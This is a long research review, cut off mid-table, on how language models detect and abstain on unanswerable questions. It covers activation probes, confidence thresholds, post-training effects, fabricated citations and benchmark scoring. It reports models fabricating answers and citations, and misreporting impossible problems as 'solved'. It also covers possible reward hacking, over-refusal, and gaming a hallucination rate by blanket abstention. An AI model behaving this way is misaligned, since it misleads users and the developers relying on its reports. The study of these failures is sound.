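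For each answer, Wagner recorded the average probability the model gave to the words it produced, on a logarithmic scale, and how widely it spread its probability over possible first words. These two numbers served as the measure of confidence. Wagner also recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at the end of the question and before the answer began. Simple classifiers then learned to predict correctness and answerability from each source, and Wagner tested them on questions they hadn't seen. The AUROCs were:

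| Model | Correctness from confidence | Answerability from confidence | Correctness from activations | Answerability from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The correctness figures are imprecise because the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figure is 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.76.

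Even the modest answerability figures for confidence may overstate what it reveals. Right answers tend to have high confidence, and they all belong to answerable questions, so a score that tracked only correctness would still get an answerability AUROC above 0.5. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right. If its fabrications had the same spread of confidence as its wrong answers, the expected AUROC would be

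0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.64,

close to the measured 0.67. The average confidence levels support this reading. On a standardised scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for fabricated answers to unanswerable questions. The model expressed about as much doubt about an invented answer as about an ordinary mistake. The answerability score from its activations had the opposite pattern, with averages of 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90.

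The classifier was trained to put right and wrong answers in the same class, so Wagner checked whether that explained why their scores were so similar. A version trained only on right answers and unanswerable questions still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. So inside the models, questions they got wrong looked much more like questions they got right than like unanswerable ones.

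### How much the wording gives away

An AUROC of 0.99 could mean that the models represent answerability almost perfectly, but it could also reflect differences in style and vocabulary between SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. These include questions about the future, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, along with matters of taste, philosophical puzzles and open scientific questions. They took the 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections of trivia and reading questions, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but this did not remove the differences in style and vocabulary.

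Wagner tested a classifier that used only which words a question contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the signal in the activations on SelfAware could therefore come from whether a question sounds philosophical or speculative.

Some of the signal carries over to questions with different wording. Wagner asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The classifier trained on SelfAware separated the real from the invented with an AUROC of 0.76, and one trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Confidence in the answer did better on the country questions, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it hadn't seen. Confidence is therefore a weak signal only for unanswerable questions that a model answers fluently.

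The choice of classifier affects how well the signal carries over to new datasets. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) studied questions about passages that may not contain the answer. A trained classifier found 30.2% fewer of the unanswerable questions, on average, when moved to a new dataset. A simpler score, based on the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable questions, found only 7.4% fewer. An unanswerability detector tested on the dataset it came from can therefore look much better than it will be in use.

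Asking a model directly can also help identify unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked the models whether they could correctly answer each SelfAware question, the probability of "yes" predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. Developers can't assume that asking will work on a model they haven't tested.

### False premises in real questions

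A fairer test would take both kinds of question from the same people. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and found that about a quarter rested on a false premise. One user asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Annotators relied on the most upvoted reply to decide whether a premise was false, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Some cases remained ambiguous because it isn't always clear what the asker had assumed.

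Wagner tested the five models on 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without. The answers are too long to check against a simple key, so CREPE shows only whether a signal tracks answerability:

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
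| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Activations, trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
| Activations, average difference | 0.74–0.78 |

Once the difference in style is removed, a question's wording reveals little about whether its premise is sound, and the signal in the activations drops from near-perfect to moderate. That signal is still a better guide than anything the models say. When asked directly, they mostly said the premises were sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of soundness of 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones.

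This matters for a common remedy, telling the model to check the premises. Wagner gave Llama 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 with sound premises. With an ordinary prompt, Llama never explicitly challenged a premise. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models more critical, but Qwen's challenges did not distinguish false premises from sound ones.

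Wagner then used the activations to choose which questions got the critical prompt. With this prompt on about a third of the questions, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Wagner calls this a threefold gain in precision, but when half the questions had false premises, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose only from 56% to 75%. On the forum, where sound questions outnumber the others three to one, that share would rise from about 30% to 50%. Finding a false premise also doesn't guarantee a good correction. When Llama got the critical prompt for every question, an automatic check accepted its correction for only 47% of the false premises.

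### Setting two thresholds

Abstention systems often apply a single threshold to confidence. Since fabrications and ordinary mistakes get similar confidence, the threshold must be high to keep out the fabrications, and it then blocks many right answers as well. Wagner's alternative uses an answerability score s_A from the activations and a confidence score s_C, each with its own threshold. The system answers only if

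s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C.

Wagner required the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and used a separate part to check that they met both limits with 90% confidence. For Llama, the system let through none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part and 3 of the 18 wrong answers. Allowing for chance, the true rates were at most 7% and 38%.

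In a third part of the data, this caution blocked some right answers. Llama answered 16 of the answerable questions there correctly. Of these 16 right answers, the two-threshold system let through 12 (0.75), while a single confidence threshold under the same limits let through 5 (0.31). A combined score learned from both signals let through 13, but separate thresholds let a developer limit fabrications and ordinary mistakes separately and see which signal blocked an answer.

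With 16 questions, the comparison is fragile. Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data. The two-threshold system met both limits in 68 of them for Llama, with an average coverage of 0.59, but in only 18 for Gemma. In the original division, it met both limits for just two of the five models, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also sets a limit, but on the share of correct answers that the system withholds. Within that limit, it maximises abstention on unanswerable questions. This method suits a developer who worries mainly about false refusals, while Wagner's suits one who must keep fabrications below a fixed rate.

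### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

If a model's activations contain information about answerability, the model could in principle use it to decline, but often it doesn't. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A model might answer "0". Because the rules are formal, Du and Hu could compare these questions with closely matched answerable ones without relying on anyone's opinion about what is knowable.

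They tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. First they removed from the activations the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, such as topic and format. The average remaining difference between impossible and answerable questions gave them a direction in activation space. Before the model had written anything, how closely a new question's activations lined up with this direction predicted whether the question was impossible, with an average AUROC of 0.939. Yet the models almost never declined explicitly, and samples of 50 impossible questions produced no plain refusals.

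Du and Hu suggest that the signal isn't connected to the mechanism that models use for safety refusals. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. Son and colleagues found a much higher similarity, 0.70 to 0.79, between knowledge and safety refusals, but they kept only questions that the models refused, while Du and Hu looked at questions that the models usually tried to answer. The removal step also lowered Du and Hu's similarity, which averaged 0.24 without it and reached 0.78 in one case. Their result shows that a model can represent impossibility without refusing, but it doesn't settle how many mechanisms for refusal a model has.

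The researchers tested whether the direction affects behavior by adding it to Mistral 7B's activations as the model wrote. This made the model treat answerable problems as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model less likely to flag impossible problems that it had previously flagged. Three other models gave less consistent results, and on passages that lacked the answer the effects were weak or too rare to measure. The direction can influence a reply, at least on formal questions, but adding it produces false refusals as readily as correct ones.

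*Reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, make the gap easier to see. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two of them problems with missing facts. A second model read the working to judge whether it mentioned that something was missing. The researchers could then split abstention into two steps:

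abstention rate = recognition rate × share of recognised cases in which the model abstains.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the gap in 45.3% of the problems but abstained on only 18.6%, or about 41% of those it had recognised. The researchers then tried two kinds of training. Plain reinforcement learning gave 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, took away 1 point for abstaining on a complete problem, and gave 0 for other answers. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, added a written verdict on whether the problem was answerable, which the model had to give before trying to solve it. A verdict of "unanswerable" ended the working at once, and a reply that matched the verdict earned extra reward. The results, in percent, were:

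| Model and training | Recognised | Abstained | Abstained once recognised | Complete problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, before | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
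| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 | 93.4 |

The recognition rates cover only the incomplete problems, so a model that briefly raised the possibility of missing information on every problem would also score well. This makes them weaker evidence of recognition than an AUROC that includes answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on both answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable ones, but for most of the models, classifiers using their activations could distinguish the two kinds with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

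Much larger gaps appear when researchers ask models directly whether a question is flawed. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 faulty science questions. The models pointed out the fault in 10% to 35% of cases when simply asked to answer, and in 75% to 95% when asked whether the question had an issue. But the test contained no sound questions, and Wagner's models often objected to sound premises when told to look for errors, so some of that 75% to 95% may reflect general suspicion rather than recognition of the fault.

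*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) avoided this weakness by using 30 mechanics problems, each in a sound and an impossible version, with a prompt that didn't mention flaws. In one impossible version, the model had to analyse a beam whose end lifts off its support, but a gauge reading in the question showed that the end had moved down. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Claude models gave 90 replies to the impossible versions and failed to reject the problem in 12. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved".

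Whether such a reply is a failure depends on who uses it. An engineer who reads the explanation learns about the faulty gauge, but a program that reads only the status receives numbers for a problem with no solution. Eight of the 12 cases came from problems about this type of beam, where ignoring the gauge is a natural fix. Replies to questions about images can be harder to excuse. *TRAPSBench* (2026) describes a model that says it is impossible to tell which side of a die is showing, then names a colour.

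### What training can change

A model can become more accurate without getting better at spotting unanswerable questions. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of answerable medical questions right but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct option. Its prompt contained no warning that such questions might appear.

Training on unanswerable questions can also improve one step of abstention more than the other. Before training, Qwen3-30B recognised 52.9% of the incomplete problems. If Judge-Then-Solve had only made the model act on what it already recognised, abstention would have risen from 21.1% to about 52.5%. It reached 72.4%, so about three fifths of the gain came from acting on recognition and the rest from recognising more. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, Judge-Then-Solve raised Qwen's recognition by only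 3.5 points. Judged by the abstention rate alone, these useful gains would have looked like a large improvement in the model's ability to spot missing facts.

Better abstention also does not show that a model's confidence has started to track its mistakes. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstention on unanswerable questions improved much more during training than accuracy on answerable ones. Neither figure measures whether the model became more doubtful about the answers it got wrong. To measure that, a developer needs AUROC for correctness on the answerable questions, alongside AUROC for answerability and the abstention rate for each of Wagner's three classes. Averaging the abstention rate over all answerable questions would mix false refusals with abstentions that avoid an error.

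Changing the reply format can shift these rates without any training. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with the option "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name the defect. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, though it had rejected 23 to 29 in earlier runs with the original options. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9, but it solved 19 sound problems, down from 24. A developer who compares a model before and after training therefore has to keep the prompt and the options the same, or the effect of a format change could be mistaken for learning.

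## How do models behave on unanswerable questions without special training?

Most chatbots are trained to follow instructions and give replies that people like, but not specifically to handle unanswerable questions. Their behavior without such training is the baseline for judging any method meant to improve it. Researchers first measured this behavior on a large scale in 2025, using models that developers have since replaced.

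### The first large measurements

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models on them. They mainly measured the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Models abstained on almost all of the questions in one set that nobody can answer, but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, with the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 abstaining about equally often.

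The effect of post-training depended on the kind of question. The researchers tracked the changes in Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, and then training on pairs of better and worse replies, made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. It abstained less on questions that lacked needed facts, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention again.

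Training for reasoning had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Raising the reasoning limit of one of them from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or made it worse.

A model that abstained on every question would score 100% on this measure, but when these models abstained in 2025, the question was usually unanswerable. The scores are more likely to overstate the models' performance than understate it, because the automatic grader counted caveats as abstention. The grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

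Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by testing four small models before and after it. The models trained on competition mathematics and earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

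The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The results for the same model were:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable SelfAware questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School word problems solved (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
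| Mixed mathematics problems solved (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Undergraduate problems solved (Minerva) | 23% | 19% |
| Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

SelfAware isn't about mathematics, so Shi and colleagues took the 99% as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The lower solving rates could also include false refusals, which the researchers didn't count separately from wrong answers. Some of the training may have rewarded false refusals, since about 13% of the altered problems in a hand-checked sample were faulty.

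The right amount of unanswerable training material also varied between models. When it made up 10% of the training data, the smallest model still declined only 4% of the word problems, and it did not abstain reliably until the share reached 30%. When it made up 50%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25%, compared with 36% when the training data included none.

### When the subject of a question is missing

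*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) covers newer models: two Gemma models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers took 142 factual questions and removed the main subject from each. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The five models answered both versions, with these results:

| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
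|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

About a third of the time, the models responded with a request for the missing subject. Otherwise they answered as usual, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. An answer counted as right if it matched the original key. Some shortened questions still contained strong clues, but in other cases a right answer was a fabrication that happened to match.

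The wording of the answers gave users little warning. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The study's three-level scale of doubt separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Removing the subject did produce more hedging, but on right and wrong answers alike:

| Share of answers with a hedge | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 22.3% | 27.3% |
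| Right answers | 8.2% | 16.4% |

Cacioli's formula for two-level signals converts these rates to an AUROC of about 0.57 for the full questions and 0.55 for the shortened ones. The models expressed somewhat more doubt on the shortened questions, but they were no better at indicating which answers to doubt. They mentioned the missing context or said which subject they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to shortened questions.

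These results describe default behavior, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the study included no proprietary models. Two raters agreed closely, but both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers later changed 247 labels. Without this correction, the models would have seemed to guess much more often than they did.

Public chatbots can make the same mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, but where the law differs between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. If a user doesn't say which nation they live in, the chatbot should ideally ask or explain how the rules differ.

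### More confident errors after post-training

Models may give such unqualified answers partly because post-training makes them more certain. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models, which had only been pretrained, with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered about 22,000 trivia questions. The questions all had answers, so the study is about ordinary mistakes. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the words of its answer.

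The base models made between 38 and 104 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95. The tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. That ratio overstates how much less reliable high confidence became, because the tuned models also gave many more right answers at that level. The counts for Mistral-7B were:

| Mistral-7B, confidence of at least 0.95 | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
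|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,378 | 97 | 4% |
| Tuned | 4,133 | 1,366 | 25% |

Across the five pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. This is a large increase for an app that shows every answer above 0.95.

Asking again usually didn't expose these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

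Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures only partly support this. They tested three tuned models without the usual chat format, using the same plain text prompts they had given the base models. Confident errors fell from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B (the base model made 18) and from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B (the base model made 63). The chat format therefore accounted for about 85% of LLaMA's increase and half of Mistral's. Chatbot users are exposed to the full increase whatever its cause, because their messages always arrive in the chat format.

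These results are compatible with AbstentionBench, which found that the early stages of post-training increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. A model can learn to decline familiar types of question and also become more certain when it does answer.

### Citations to works that don't exist

A model may be unable to supply a fact because it hasn't memorised it or because the fact doesn't exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared the two cases using 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. Models are unlikely to have memorised the rarely cited works, so they would struggle to give correct citations in either of the last two groups. Correct citations do exist for the rarely cited works, but any citation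 for a nonexistent work is a fabrication.

Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure works. The study then tested 12 open models, consisting of three base models and nine versions from later stages of their training. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage. But it rose about as steeply on well-known works, so the prediction failed, and it failed again when Naboulsi added three more models. The increase was less steep on nonexistent works, possibly because the rate there had less room to grow.

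The base models' low fabrication rates don't mean they were careful, since the OLMo-2 base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for the finished version. Most of the increase in fabrication came with supervised fine-tuning. Two of Naboulsi's three original model families were Tülu 3 models, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 models also abstained less on questions with missing facts after this stage.

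When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the estimated share of the post-trained models' responses that contained a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources raised the share only to 45%, so length explains just part of the rise. Naboulsi considers whether training had rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, but concludes that the experiment can't establish this. The models may have been following the instruction to supply two citations.

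The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search did much of the checking. On 150 citations that Naboulsi also checked by hand, the model's weighted accuracy was 72%, and it typically erred by calling real citations fabricated. Before a correction to the checking procedure, the measured rise was smaller, from 32% to 57%.

As with the impossible problems in the previous section, the models' activations contained information that their replies didn't show. A classifier trained on activations from Tülu 3 8B separated fabricated citations from real ones on new questions with an AUROC of 0.886. A general truth classifier, trained on ordinary true and false statements, did no better than chance on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.434.

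### Asking for caution in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general instruction describing when a model should abstain, and it increased abstention without many more false refusals. In the citation study, telling models that it was better to admit uncertainty than to give a wrong citation reduced the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. That share includes citations of both real and invented works, so it doesn't show whether the models mostly dropped the invented ones.

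When Huang and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to express uncertainty, its errors with a confidence of at least 0.95 fell only from 324 to 306, or 5.6%. The model also gave evasive replies in place of 34.8% of its right answers, a share about six times as large. The prompt may have removed more of the less confident errors, which this count leaves out.

Another approach is to tell the model what a mistake would cost. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models released in 2025. The prompt said that a right answer earned 1 point, abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, the *error penalty*. A model with confidence c can expect a score from answering of

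c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ.

This is above 0 only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is about 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is about 99%.

The models answered almost every question across penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that most of them largely failed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence rightly didn't change with the penalty, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect the chance of making one. But they should have declined more questions as the penalty rose.

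Prompts can still affect abstention. Kalai and colleagues got GPT-5-mini, one of the ten models, to almost stop declining questions by telling it that errors would not be penalized. But that prompt encouraged guessing.

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the threshold themselves. They took each model's stated confidence and counted the question as declined if it was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the average scores, scaled for the size of the penalty, included:

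| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models did better with the outside threshold, so a developer who knows the penalty for an error can avoid much of the loss without retraining. But all ten still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The improvement shows that the threshold blocked many answers that would have lost points, but not that the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

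### What a low hallucination rate means

The most prominent current test that penalises guessing is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The questions have answers, so the test concerns gaps in a model's knowledge. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

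Only four of the first 40 models scored above 0, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 would have done at least as well by answering "I don't know" to every question. A year later, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, by Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

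Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right. Its net score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it partly answered or declined. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, although only about one in eight of its full answers was wrong.

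A model can lower this rate by abstaining more, with no improvement in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. One way to change it is to withdraw half of its answers at random. Another is to withdraw 20 wrong answers and 5 right ones:

| Behavior | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
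| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| Half of answers withdrawn at random | 30 | 15 | 55 | 21% | 15 |
| Mostly wrong answers withdrawn | 55 | 10 | 35 | 22% | 45 |
| Everything declined | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Random and selective abstention give nearly the same hallucination rate, and declining every question gives a rate of zero. The net score separates random from selective abstention here, but random abstention also improves it when a model is wrong more often than right. If a model gets 20 questions right and 70 wrong, its net score is −50, and withdrawing half of its answers at random would raise that to −25.

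Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in the current results, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models can store few facts, so their low rates reflect how often they abstain on questions they don't answer correctly. The rates don't measure how many questions they declined but could have answered.

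The same uncertainty applies to the large models. Claude models have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored at most 64. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, it got at most about 65% of the questions right. At that level, it would have answered about 1.4% of all the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about a third. It made far fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2 but also gave fewer right answers. To find out which model abstains more selectively, someone would have to make both answer the questions they declined.

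Hallucination rates also affect a model's place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. Unlike most benchmarks, this gives developers some reward when their models abstain, but the reward doesn't depend on abstaining on the right questions. The model with 20 right and 70 wrong answers has a hallucination rate of 87.5%. If it declined every question on AA-Omniscience, it would lose 2 points on the index for accuracy and gain about 4.4 for not hallucinating.

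## Does penalising wrong answers reduce fabrication?

Stating a penalty in the prompt rarely makes a model abstain, but developers can build the penalty into the reward used in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a penalty λ. "I don't know" then scores better than a fabrication, whereas ordinary grading gives both 0.

### When answering pays

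The rule for when to answer is the same as for a penalty stated in the prompt. Answering pays only if the chance of being right, c, is above λ/(1 + λ), and the loss from answering below that threshold grows with the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance is above | Average reward for answering at 60% | Average reward for answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
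| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with an 80% chance of being correct should answer if the penalty is 1 or 3 and abstain if it is 9. A penalty of 0 gives the ordinary reward, which favors guessing because the threshold for answering is 0.

Some researchers fix the penalty for an error at 1 and instead vary the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then scores c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average, which is more than r only if c is above (1 + r)/2. An abstention reward of 0.5 gives a threshold of 75%, and 0.8 gives 90%. If the reward is negative, say −0.5, abstaining is penalised half as much as an error, and answering is the better choice whenever c is above 25%. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that this is the same decision as when the penalty λ varies, with λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

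The model has no access to its chance of being right during training. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, in which the model attempts each question several times and responses that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose λ is 1 and four attempts give one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is (1 − 2 + 0)/4 = −0.25, so the abstention, which scores 0, becomes more likely. With two right answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. In general, abstention becomes more likely if λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones. This is the same threshold, applied to the share of the group's answers that are right.

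### Why answerable questions must be in the mix

An answer to an unanswerable question is never right, so it earns −λ, and abstaining earns more whenever the penalty λ is above 0. But if the training set contains only unanswerable questions, a model can earn the highest possible reward by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Suppose the penalty is 1 and the model gets 80% of answerable questions right when it tries. Over 100 training questions, three ways of behaving would earn:

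| Training questions | Answer all | Abstain on all | Answer only the answerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unanswerable | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 unanswerable, 50 answerable | −20 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 unanswerable, 90 answerable | 44 | 0 | 54 |

In the first row, a model scores no higher for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the other rows, doing so scores highest, so the scoring favors it. A model that can't tell them apart does best by abstaining on every question in the second row and answering every question in the third. The model must also be able to get some of the answerable questions right often enough to clear the threshold, or its best choice will still be to abstain on all of them.

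Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that raising the share of unanswerable questions in training can make a model refuse many more answerable ones, but that the effect depends on the model's earlier training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia before answering. For this comparison, they used ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, added unanswerable questions to the training set, and tested the model on three sets of answerable questions. With 10% unanswerable questions in training, the model refused 6% of the test questions and got 48% right. With 30%, it refused 52% and got 31% right. But when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, then trained it with 30% unanswerable questions, it refused only 2% of the test questions.

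Most experiments with error penalties use only questions that have answers. They measure whether a model abstains on questions that are too hard for it, which is not quite the same as recognising that a question has no answer.

### What a larger penalty does

Mohamadi and colleagues first tested 11 models with penalties stated only in the prompt. This had as little effect as it did in the study by Wang and colleagues. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, even with penalties of up to 100, though GPT-4o's abstention rate on graduate-level science questions rose from 5% to 21%.

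They then trained separate copies of a model with different penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Qwen3.5-4B trained on hard competition problems from the MATH collection, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). The results on new questions, in percent, were:

| Penalty λ | MATH right | MATH wrong | MATH declined | Medical right | Medical wrong | Medical declined |
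|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
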